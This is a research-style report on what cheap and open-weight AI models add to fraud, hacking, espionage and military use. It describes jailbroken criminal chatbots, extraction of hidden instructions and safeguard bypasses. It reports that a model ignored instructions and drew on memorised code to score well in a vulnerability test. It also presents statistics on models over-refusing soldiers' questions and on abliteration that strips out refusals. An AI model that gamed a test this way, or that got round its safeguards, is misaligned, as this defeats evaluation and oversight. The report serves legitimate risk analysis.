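Fraudsters had little reason to use models with their refusals removed, because most of their requests looked innocent. A request to make a message sound warmer or to translate it into Spanish doesn't reveal a fraud. Removing refusals is more useful for requests that name the crime.

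*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found a similar preference for mainstream products, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that AI had mainly affected schemes that were already highly automated, such as social media bots and search-result manipulation, along with some romance scams. They also found encouraging evidence that models' safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm.

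AI companies' reports provide further cases, but they seldom help to compare cheap models with expensive ones because, as Mai and colleagues note, incident reports rarely specify which model the offender used. OpenAI had reported disrupting over 40 malicious networks by late 2025, as Heiding and Lermen note, though not all malicious networks commit fraud. Mai and colleagues also cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI of people using AI to profile victims and to get remote jobs under false identities.

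### Chatbots sold to criminals

Some sellers offer chatbots made for crime. The best known, WormGPT, went on sale on a hacking forum in June 2023 for €60 to €100 a month. It ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters that was released in 2021, before refusal training was common. Its makers shut it down that August, on the day a journalist identified one of them.

Other sellers then took over the WormGPT name. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, gained access to two of their services and describes them in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (2025). One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the other on Grok, a closed model from xAI. Simonovich got both chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions, and the first chatbot's instructions mentioned Mixtral. The evidence for Grok is weaker because it relies partly on the chatbot's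 description of itself.

Neither seller had built a new model. The Grok service sent its customers' requests to xAI with a jailbreak, so xAI could have shut it down by closing the account. Mistral has no such control over a private copy of Mixtral. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that sellers usually assemble these services from open-source models. Subscribers are often paying for convenience, because they could download an altered model for free.

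Demand for these brands seems modest. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched about 373,000 posts and comments from fraud-related communities on Dread, a darknet forum. They found 375 mentions of ChatGPT, compared with 109 of WormGPT and four similar products combined. Hughes and colleagues also think the importance of such "Dark AI" is overstated.

### What the fraud figures count

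In 2025 the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about fraud involving AI, with reported losses of over $893 million, according to Sundriyal and colleagues. That is about $40,000 per complaint, and the total is roughly a twentieth of the $16.6 billion that Americans reported losing to all cyber-enabled crime in 2024.

The count depends on what victims notice. A person may suspect AI after a strange video call but has no way to tell whether a model translated a text message. The count therefore probably misses much of the routine use that Gressel's insiders described, though some victims may wrongly blame AI. It also doesn't show which models the fraudsters used.

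Most official figures don't separate AI fraud from other fraud. Mai and colleagues report that British police put annual losses from romance fraud at £106 million, which covers cases with and without AI. The US Federal Trade Commission estimated that fraud of every kind could have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, including unreported losses, according to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026). Reported losses that year were $12.5 billion. Because the total is so uncertain, a rise in fraud caused by cheap models would be hard to detect.

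### Recruits and money

Much of the evidence suggests that writing limits fraud less than other parts of the work do, which may explain why cheap models have not already transformed it. For example, fraudsters commonly move stolen money through mule accounts, which belong to people they have recruited, often through fake job offers or romance scams. A chatbot can help recruit these people, but the fraudster still needs their bank accounts.

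On Dread, only five of about 11,000 posts and comments in the money-laundering community mentioned AI. The hacking community accounted for 62% of all AI mentions. These counts are weak evidence of how much people use AI, because someone can translate messages with ChatGPT every day without discussing it on a forum. But they suggest that launderers haven't found much about AI worth discussing.

Romance-baiting groups also leave the final step to people. Gressel's insiders said senior specialists take over once a victim trusts the scammer, because a mistake then would waste weeks of work.

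The insiders named cost as the main barrier to automating the rest, since trafficked labour was cheaper than a model. That may no longer be true. In *Victim as a Service* (2025), researchers used Kimi K2, a large open-weight model, to pose as victims and talk to scammers. The model cost $72.61 a month. At its busiest, their system processed about 90 input tokens for every output token, and input tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash cost a quarter as much as for Kimi K2. The same conversations would probably cost less than $20 a month with that model today.

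Using cheap models to chat with potential victims could change who becomes a target, even if the number of specialists stays the same. Romance-baiting groups now drop people who have little money or reply too slowly, because workers' time is limited. If models handled the chats, the groups could keep many more going and pass only the most promising victims to the specialists.

Small scams could grow faster, because scammers don't need a specialist to collect a $35 delivery fee. Squire points out that a scammer would still need a convincing listing, an account that the marketplace doesn't delete and a way to move the money. So marketplaces and payment companies can still block a scam even if its conversations cost less than a cent.

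## What have cheap and open models added to hacking and espionage?

Open-weight models have given anyone who can run them hacking capabilities that only a few restricted models had in spring 2026. In tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned software flaws into working attacks about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to trusted defenders. GLM-5.3's cheap Flash version built an attack on the Chrome browser for about $20. There is much less public evidence of criminals or spies doing serious harm with open-weight models than there is of the models' capabilities, and the best-documented attacks involved closed models.

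A model's ability matters more in hacking than in fraud. Almost any model can write a friendly message, but an attack on a well-protected program fails if any step fails.

### Which GLM-5.3 did Z.ai release?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It had let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from later training. Z.ai acknowledged in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". Anthropic, by contrast, had kept such tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5 as a first layer of protection.

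eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* puts the GLM-5.3 base model at 700 billion parameters, while DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the released model at 320 billion. Flash has 320 billion parameters, so the DeepLearning.AI article probably confused the two models. Z.ai released the full model's weights around 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. It has also released the weights of Flash, which was available by late September, when Anthropic reported testing it.

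Even at 4 bits per parameter, the full model takes up about 350 gigabytes and Flash about 160, so anyone without a powerful server has to rent them from a host such as Z.ai.

### Turning known flaws into attacks

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its makers never intended. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance.

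Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own most capable models closed, so it benefits if open-weight models look dangerous. But government testers have got similar results using ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. (Anthropic's total of 410 would fit ten attempts at each.) A grading tool runs the code that the model submits and gives up to 16 points for what it achieves. A full score means that the model can run arbitrary code.

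Japan's AI Safety Institute gave three models one attempt at each flaw. These are its results, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

| Model | Average score, out of 16 | Flaws where it reached the top level | Flaws where it reached the top three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

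GLM-5.3 exploited seven of the 41 flaws (17%) to run code of its choice. Anthropic's figure was 12%, so it doesn't appear to have exaggerated. Z.ai's own average score was about 8.7. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, got about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts at each flaw.

The results also show how quickly open models improved. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Opus 4.8 as an agent, at about half the cost. GLM-5.2 was well behind at writing exploits, but its successor, which Z.ai announced only two months later, was well ahead.

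The Japanese testers nearly missed the improvement. In their first run GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61, because it submitted nothing to the grading tool for 32 of the 41 flaws. They then changed three settings in the harness, mostly affecting how it passed the model's earlier reasoning back to the model, and the average rose almost fourteenfold. A low score on a test like this may therefore reflect the harness more than the model, and attackers can keep adjusting their own harness until it works.

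Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 flaws took 74 hours and cost about $679 in model fees. Including failed attempts, that is about $97 for each flaw it exploited to run arbitrary code.

But these scores don't show that GLM-5.3 can break into a working browser. The test ran V8 alone, without the sandbox that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. The flaws were also public, so the model may have read about them, or even seen exploits for them, during training.

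Remembered code has helped GLM-5.3 in other security tests. The security company Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model had drawn on code it remembered in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Its score for finding flaws in well-known programs may therefore overstate how well it would do with software it has never seen.

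### Breaking into Firefox

The research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on a complete, up-to-date browser. The test used the patch gap, the time between a developer publishing the code that fixes a flaw and users receiving the update. Anyone who can work backwards from the fix to the flaw can attack users who don't have the update yet.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used Firefox's published fixes to build a web page that stole a file from any visitor's computer, without the visitor clicking on anything. The attack worked on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

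GLM-5.3 usually needed more than one flaw. In one attempt it gained control of memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the file, so it had to add several more stages. The attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw from a published fix with another that nobody had made public. This suggests that the model can do more than repeat attacks it has read about. Epoch reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which fixed it on 27 October.

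Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, excluding preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including building a realistic test environment and running early trials, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions attacked. The average would fall with each further version, so the method is better suited to a group that attacks continually than to someone who wants to break into one computer once.

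The same approach failed on Chrome, despite the researchers spending about another $100,000. They caution that better prompts or a newer open model might succeed.

### Flash and Haiku

Flash's Chrome attack cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, and Anthropic described it as reliable, according to Le Fil IA (2026). The French site's AI agents wrote this summary from a news report on Anthropic's tests.

This test probably started from a different point than Epoch's failed test of the larger model, which could explain the apparent contradiction. If Flash began with a known flaw, as in Anthropic's other exploit tests, its task was much easier than finding a flaw from a recent fix and then defeating all of a current browser's protections. The $20.40 attack is therefore weak evidence that Flash could break into an updated copy of Chrome.

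Flash's success is better evidence about cheap models. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs about the same as Flash, but it ran code of its choice in only four of 410 attempts on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. One success is too few to give a comparable rate for Flash, but Flash can clearly build an attack that most models could not a year earlier. Price is therefore no longer a safe guide to what a model can do. Anthropic can defend lighter cybersecurity safeguards for Haiku because it measured Haiku's ability and found it low, but the same argument would fail for a model like Flash.

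A bill this low can still cover a long job. At Flash's list price, $20.40 would pay for reading 136 million tokens. Reading that much with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost over $1,000 before any discount for repeated text. Low prices help attackers because they can afford the many failed attempts that attacks involve.

### Attacks on whole networks

A working exploit gets an attacker into one program. To steal something valuable, the attacker often has to move from there through a network, find the right machine and copy the data out.

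Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It used its first foothold to reach internal services, coordinated work on several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools. Leading closed models do much better. In a separate assessment, though the tests weren't identical, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

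Counting a model as successful if it succeeds at least once ignores its failures, which matter more in a real network than in a simulation. An attacker with cheap tokens can let a model fail many times against a browser on a private machine. Failed attempts inside a company's network may set off alarms, so a model that succeeds only occasionally is less useful for the later stages of an attack than for writing the exploit.

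### How well do GLM-5.3's refusals hold?

GLM-5.3's refusals do little to prevent misuse, even in the official version. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic's position as a competitor affects the second half of this comparison most, because it chose the techniques and knows its own defences better than anyone. The comparison is also between Claude with its full protection, including classifiers, and a model that has to rely mainly on its training. Independent work supports the finding about GLM-5.3 itself. The model refused none of Irregular's attack tasks, and Ament and colleagues, who described their Firefox work to it as a security exercise, met no refusals either.

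They also met no resistance from the companies that hosted the model, including Z.ai. On this evidence, an attacker with a plausible explanation might not need a private copy, let alone one of the altered versions on Hugging Face.

Z.ai's two-week delay couldn't make up for this. It gave security partners early access to the model, but any weakness left in the safeguards at release became permanent in every downloaded copy.

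### How far behind are open models?

Several organisations have estimated how long open-weight models take to match the hacking ability of the best closed ones. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

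| Tester | Month in 2026 | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | September | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Two of these figures come from release dates. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had similar cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

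CAISI's and Epoch's estimates of how far the same model lags behind closed models differ by two or three months, probably because they used different tests. A model may be nearly level with closed models at writing exploits but far behind at attacking networks, as GLM-5.3 seems to be. A single estimate of the lag doesn't show this difference, so neither estimate is clearly better.

The lag between closed models and comparable open ones gives defenders a head start. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and gave it first to organisations that look after important software, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws before attackers could download anything comparable. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after the announcement.

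The estimates compare models' full abilities, which attackers may not be able to use in full. When CAISI tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier open-weight model, it ran the closed American models with their outer safeguards off to measure everything they could do. A criminal who opens an account with an American company gets the version with the safeguards on, so an open-weight model could be the most useful one available to them even while it is months behind.

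### What have attackers done with AI?

In the clearest espionage case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, spies used Claude Code after splitting their work into innocent-looking tasks. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first large-scale espionage campaign in which AI did almost all the work. There is little doubt that the spies used Claude, because it is a closed model and Anthropic had the records.

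Booz Allen, a consultancy that wants the US government to invest more in AI for cyber defence and attack, also cites two incidents from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agent accidentally attacked Hugging Face. This shows what a closed model can do, but it wasn't misuse. By mid-August, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous hacking tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen doesn't name a model, but the tools can't have run on a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, because its weights hadn't been released yet.

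At least one reported case involves an open-weight model. According to 日本時事新聞, Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions attackers who installed one in a cloud account they had hijacked. The report doesn't identify the model or the attackers. This method would give attackers the powerful machines a large model needs at the victim's expense, and the model's developer would see none of the traffic.

The known cases may give a misleading picture of which models attackers prefer, because only the companies that run closed models have records to search. Investigators usually can't tell from an exploit which model wrote it, so they would have to find the attacker's own files or machines to identify a privately run copy of a model.

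Ordinary criminals may also have little need for new exploits. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), the security writer Adrian Sanabria found good evidence that attackers use AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out some parts of an attack. But by mid-September, Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks on previously unknown flaws. Criminals want easy money, and many organisations still haven't repaired flaws that are years old.

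Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a model that helps with many criminal tasks could be a larger danger than one that excels at exploits, because no single task limits most of the criminal economy. A criminal could occasionally check on a team of agents as they break into a network, stay there and spread. If the agents ran on a privately run open model, no outside company would be monitoring their activity.

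Sanabria and Saxe disagree about how urgent the danger is, but both give reasons to doubt that exploit scores are the best measure of it. If known flaws are enough for most crimes, cheap agents would mainly help criminals attack more victims at once. Criminals might then target organisations too small to be worth a skilled person's time, just as romance scammers might target less wealthy people.

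### Lambert's argument

On 6 October 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that people had exaggerated the danger of open models. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, and its weights had been public for over a month, but there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert wrote that even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more incidents but no "step change in risk". Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

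The absence of a disaster in the first month counts against the most alarming prediction, that a model at this level could cripple public infrastructure as soon as anyone could download it. But five or six weeks is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and a careful spy might stay hidden for much longer. The lack of attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 is also weak evidence, because investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used.

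A quiet September isn't enough to establish Lambert's claim about April. By late August, defenders had spent months repairing flaws with the help of Mythos Preview, and that head start may partly explain the quiet. An unprotected release in April would have given attackers and defenders the same ability at the same time, so the period after it might not have been as quiet.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October, answers critics who said that AI safety researchers had never predicted a true disaster. Lambert cites statements from April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster", and Anthropic had warned that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences. Lambert considered the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable, though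 so far the chaos had mostly affected companies that run large digital services.

By then a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures had made Lambert less confident. In the 25 October podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert and Florian Brand had already asked whether they were wrong about the risks. Five days later Lambert still largely stood by the earlier argument but was "nervous about it", and stressed that he wasn't a cybersecurity expert. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry handles software.

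Much of the remaining disagreement is about what would count as a disaster. Lambert distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder to keep people safe and public infrastructure failing. The events of October fit the first description. People who warned of severe consequences may have meant something in between, such as a large and lasting rise in theft. Neither side said in advance how large that rise would have to be to count as a disaster.

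Lambert also believes open models help balance attack and defence. There is some support for this, since Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, just as another open model helped Hugging Face in July. But the balance also depends on speed, because a defender who finds a flaw has to write a fix, test it and get it to every user, while an attacker needs only one user who hasn't received it.

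### What the October disclosures show

In late October, security researchers disclosed so many serious flaws in widely used software that people began to call the month "Black October". The flaws included PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a service that stores and manages code. Lambert also noted a rise in reported hacks, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain.

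A disclosure makes a flaw public, often together with a fix, so a rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws faster. The wave of disclosures is good evidence that AI has changed the search for flaws, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from open models. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview since April, and OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. The wave came about two months after GLM-5.3's weights were released, which fits the idea that open models contributed, but closed models had also improved over the same period.

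Open models contributed to at least one disclosure, the unpublished Firefox flaw that Epoch reported to Mozilla. To measure open models' share of the other disclosures, researchers would need to know which models the finders used.

The reported hacks are even harder to interpret. One was a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance at the end of the month. Lambert warns against reading much into it, because cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before capable AI models existed. In the evidence Lambert cites, nobody has publicly tied the theft to an AI model, open or closed.

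The disclosures could still lead to attacks with open models later. Every published fix shows attackers where a flaw was, and in the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks within two days. Firefox and Chrome now release weekly updates, which leaves several days in which an attack might work. Many organisations take far longer to update their other software, so attackers have more targets after a month with unusually many fixes.

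## What do armed forces gain from small and open models?

Small and open models let armed forces use AI without a network connection and without sending secrets to an outside company. No supplier can refuse a request or withdraw the service. The clearest gains so far are in drones, and they come mostly from small vision models, which have no built-in refusals to remove. The public evidence about military use of open language models is mostly papers, patents, tenders and announcements.

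### Why armies want their own copies

In combat, an enemy can jam the link between a drone and a data centre. A small model on the drone keeps working, but it can handle fewer situations than a large one, which needs a heavier chip and more power. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from the research institute GovAI, estimates that models as capable as today's best won't fit on most drones for at least one to three years. Even then, they may be too slow or unreliable for combat.

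Small and open models also help armed forces protect secrets away from the battlefield. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a paper from a cyber-warfare unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The unit's researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. The US Army also wants models that don't depend on outside systems. In August 2026 its AI centre and the company EdgeRunner AI announced EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model for machines with no outside connection (*EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, Intelligence Community News).

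The third reason is control. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out that the developer of a closed model can restrict it, withdraw it and watch how customers use it. Relations with a supplier can also break down, as when Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, called Anthropic's Claude a security risk and replaced it with OpenAI's models, according to *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI*. A military loses access to a closed model if either side ends the contract, but it can keep using a model it has downloaded.

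Open weights also let a military retrain the model. GovAI notes that drone developers can't fine-tune the leading American models on military data, and that those models' safeguards hinder developers who use them to write code for autonomous weapons. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the Pentagon may have to choose between a weaker American model and a Chinese one that could introduce vulnerabilities.

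### What has reached service

The evidence for claims about military AI ranges from patent applications to drones recovered from battlefields. The table lists some of the best-documented systems, roughly in order of how much harm a mistake could do.

| Use | System | Model | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | GenAI.mil, United States | ChatGPT and Gemini, both closed | In service, 2026 |
| Military chatbot | ChatBIT, China | Llama, 13B | Research paper, reported 2024 |
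| Battle planning | Xi'an Technological University, China | DeepSeek | Research summary, 2025 |
| Combat support | Norinco P60 vehicle, China | DeepSeek | Unveiled, 2025 |
| Drone swarms | Beihang University, China | DeepSeek | Patent filing, 2025 |
| Strike on a test target | Fury, United States | One model above 100B, others about 10B | Demonstration |
| Attack drone, operator picks the target | Molniya, Russia | Simple machine vision | In mass use, 2025 |
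| Attack drone, software picks the target | V2U, Russia | YOLOv5, an open vision model | Used in combat, 2025 |

The systems known to be in service use either closed chatbots or small vision models, but open language models may well be in service too, particularly in Russia. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that Russian developers adapt Mistral, Qwen and Llama for military use.

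### Paperwork, intelligence and planning

Armed forces have the least reason to run their own models for paperwork, because office staff are usually online. American troops can use ChatGPT and Gemini for controlled but unclassified work through a Pentagon website, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). But closed online models didn't suit secure offline systems, so the translation company Lilt used Llama, Google's open Gemma models or its own, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military*.

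The best-known Chinese case is ChatBIT. In November 2024, Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reported that institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built it on Meta's Llama. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version on 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Their paper didn't specify exactly what the chatbot was for. The case shows that military researchers could adapt a free model cheaply, but it gives no evidence that any unit relied on the result.

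The security company Recorded Future (2025) found patent applications from China's People's Liberation Army for using generative AI to write intelligence reports and process satellite images. Cheap closed models can contribute indirectly. Reuters reported that researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that classifies social media posts.

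By late October 2025, Reuters (2025) had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. A tender shows only what a buyer asked for, and Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products existed. The P60, a vehicle that Norinco says can carry out combat support by itself, was publicly unveiled in February 2025, but DeepSeek's part in it is unclear. DeepSeek had released its R1 model only a month earlier, which left little time to design a vehicle around it.

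The boldest claim about planning comes from researchers at Xi'an Technological University, who said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify this, and the comparison is odd because it implies that the human team would assess a scenario about every 17 seconds. The system's speed is useful only if the scenarios are realistic. At more than 200 scenarios a second, a conventional simulation probably did most of the computing, while DeepSeek set it up or interpreted the results.

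American experience also suggests that the military benefits of AI are limited. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, most American military AI still consists of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These tools greatly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in Iran, but they didn't bring strategic success.

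### Drones and the choice of targets

Russia's Molniya drone shows that a weapon can benefit from even simple AI. The operator picks a target, and vision software then keeps the drone on course, even if jamming cuts the signal. The software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without recognising what it is. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* puts the drone's original price at about $300, rising to $5,000 with better cameras and a satellite link, compared with about $50,000 for the more sophisticated Lancet. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version and 400 Lancets.

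Ukrainian engineers also build on free computer-vision tools, and one or two drones that navigate by themselves can often complete a mission that would otherwise take eight or nine, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

The V2U goes further, because its software appears to choose the target. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured drones found an Nvidia computing module that reportedly runs YOLOv5, an open model that detects objects in images and has millions of parameters rather than billions. Drones recovered in June and July 2025 still had mobile-network modems, but those recovered in October and November had none, so nobody could have steered them or called them off after launch. CSIS concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

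The lack of a modem in the later drones is strong evidence that they flew without an operator, but it reveals little about how well they could tell soldiers from civilians. In CSIS's most alarming example, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route in May 2025, circled a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. CSIS treats this as a decision by the drones, but drones recovered a month or two later still had modems, so an operator may have been involved.

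Chinese researchers are also working to fit vision models into small machines. In a 2024 paper, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that drones could keep analysing video after losing contact. A 2026 study from the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations. Reuters included both in its investigation of military distillation, but as it describes them, neither involved copying an American chatbot, so blocking access to Claude or GPT would do little to stop such work.

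Language models are starting to be used in weapons, in systems much like commercial agent pipelines. TechSpot describes a demonstration by the American company Scout AI in which a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned a mission and delegated it to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and several drones. One drone then blew up an unarmed truck without human intervention at the time. Scout's system, Fury, submits its plan for approval before it starts but can adjust it during the mission, according to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*. The drones may therefore do something that the person who approved the original plan did not approve.

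The small models are also unlikely to catch a mistake in that plan. A drone's model that receives only a location and a description of a truck has even less information than Ding and colleagues' sub-agent, which missed the harm in a full list of subtasks.

### Soldiers' questions that models refuse

Refusals are a practical problem when armed forces use a model in office software or as a planning assistant. A model that declines to discuss explosives will also decline when a soldier asks how to recognise a roadside bomb. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and so benefits if ordinary ones look unsuitable.

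US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 realistic questions that they thought a model might refuse as unsafe. Researchers put these to 31 public models and three military ones. Among the public models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most (66.7%) and GPT-5 Nano the fewest (1.5%). Because the veterans chose questions likely to trigger refusals, these rates don't show how often the models would answer soldiers' everyday questions.

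The developer mattered much more than the price or size of the model, as the share of questions answered shows.

| Developer | Larger or more expensive model | Smaller or cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 4.2% | GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro: 5.0% | Nova Micro: 4.8% |
| Google, closed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 38.0% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 42.4% |
| Google, open | Gemma 3, 27B: 48.4% | Gemma 3, 4B: 38.3% |
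| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: 39.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 46.6% |

An army can't avoid refusals simply by choosing an open-weight model, either. OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b answered only 3.0% of requests. EdgeRunner had already fine-tuned a copy of it for military work, and *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) reported that it was competitive with GPT-5 while running offline. The copy also answered 3.0%, so in this case fine-tuning didn't weaken the refusals.

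FitzGerald and colleagues then abliterated EdgeRunner 20B with thousands of different settings. The table shows some of the resulting versions and how their skill changed relative to the unedited model.

| Questions answered | Average change on military tests | Average change on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (unedited) | – | – |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% | −3.0% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
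| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% (strongest edit) | −34.2% | −10.3% |

Editing the model to answer up to about two thirds of the questions barely lowered its scores, but getting it to answer more lowered them much further. In the version that answered 79.6%, scores fell by 16.2% on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft but hardly changed on one of the tests for combat medics. On questions that heavily edited models had started to get wrong, the researchers found reasoning of the usual length that was mistaken more often. A soldier would have trouble noticing these mistakes, and a confident wrong answer can be more dangerous than a refusal.

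These losses are larger than those Arditi and colleagues found on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the two studies used different models and methods. FitzGerald and colleagues guided the edit with their tool's standard examples, which weren't military, so an edit designed around soldiers' questions might do less damage. The answer rate mostly reflects the absence of refusal phrases and doesn't show that the answers were correct.

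FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that abliteration is a stopgap, and that a military model needs its own training with no examples that teach it to refuse soldiers. Their results support the claim about training less well, because they didn't build such a model to compare. They did test one alternative, a military version of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, which answered 63.7% of questions without abliteration. Starting from a less restrictive model may therefore achieve much of the same gain.

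### When is military use misuse?

Meta said that military use of Llama broke its terms, which would make ChatBIT a misuse of the model. FitzGerald and colleagues instead consider what a soldier's duties require. They argue that military work is violent by nature and that people who defend others against terrorists have to understand terrorist tactics, so they count a model's refusal to answer a legitimate question as a failure.

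The two positions partly concern different rules. A licence states what a developer permits, while the laws of war govern what a soldier may do. A medic who consulted Llama about a wound could break a licence without doing anything unlawful. An army could commit a war crime with help from a model whose licence permits any use, as the MIT License for GLM-5.3-Flash does. "Misuse" can therefore mean breaking the developer's terms or harming people in violation of the laws of war.

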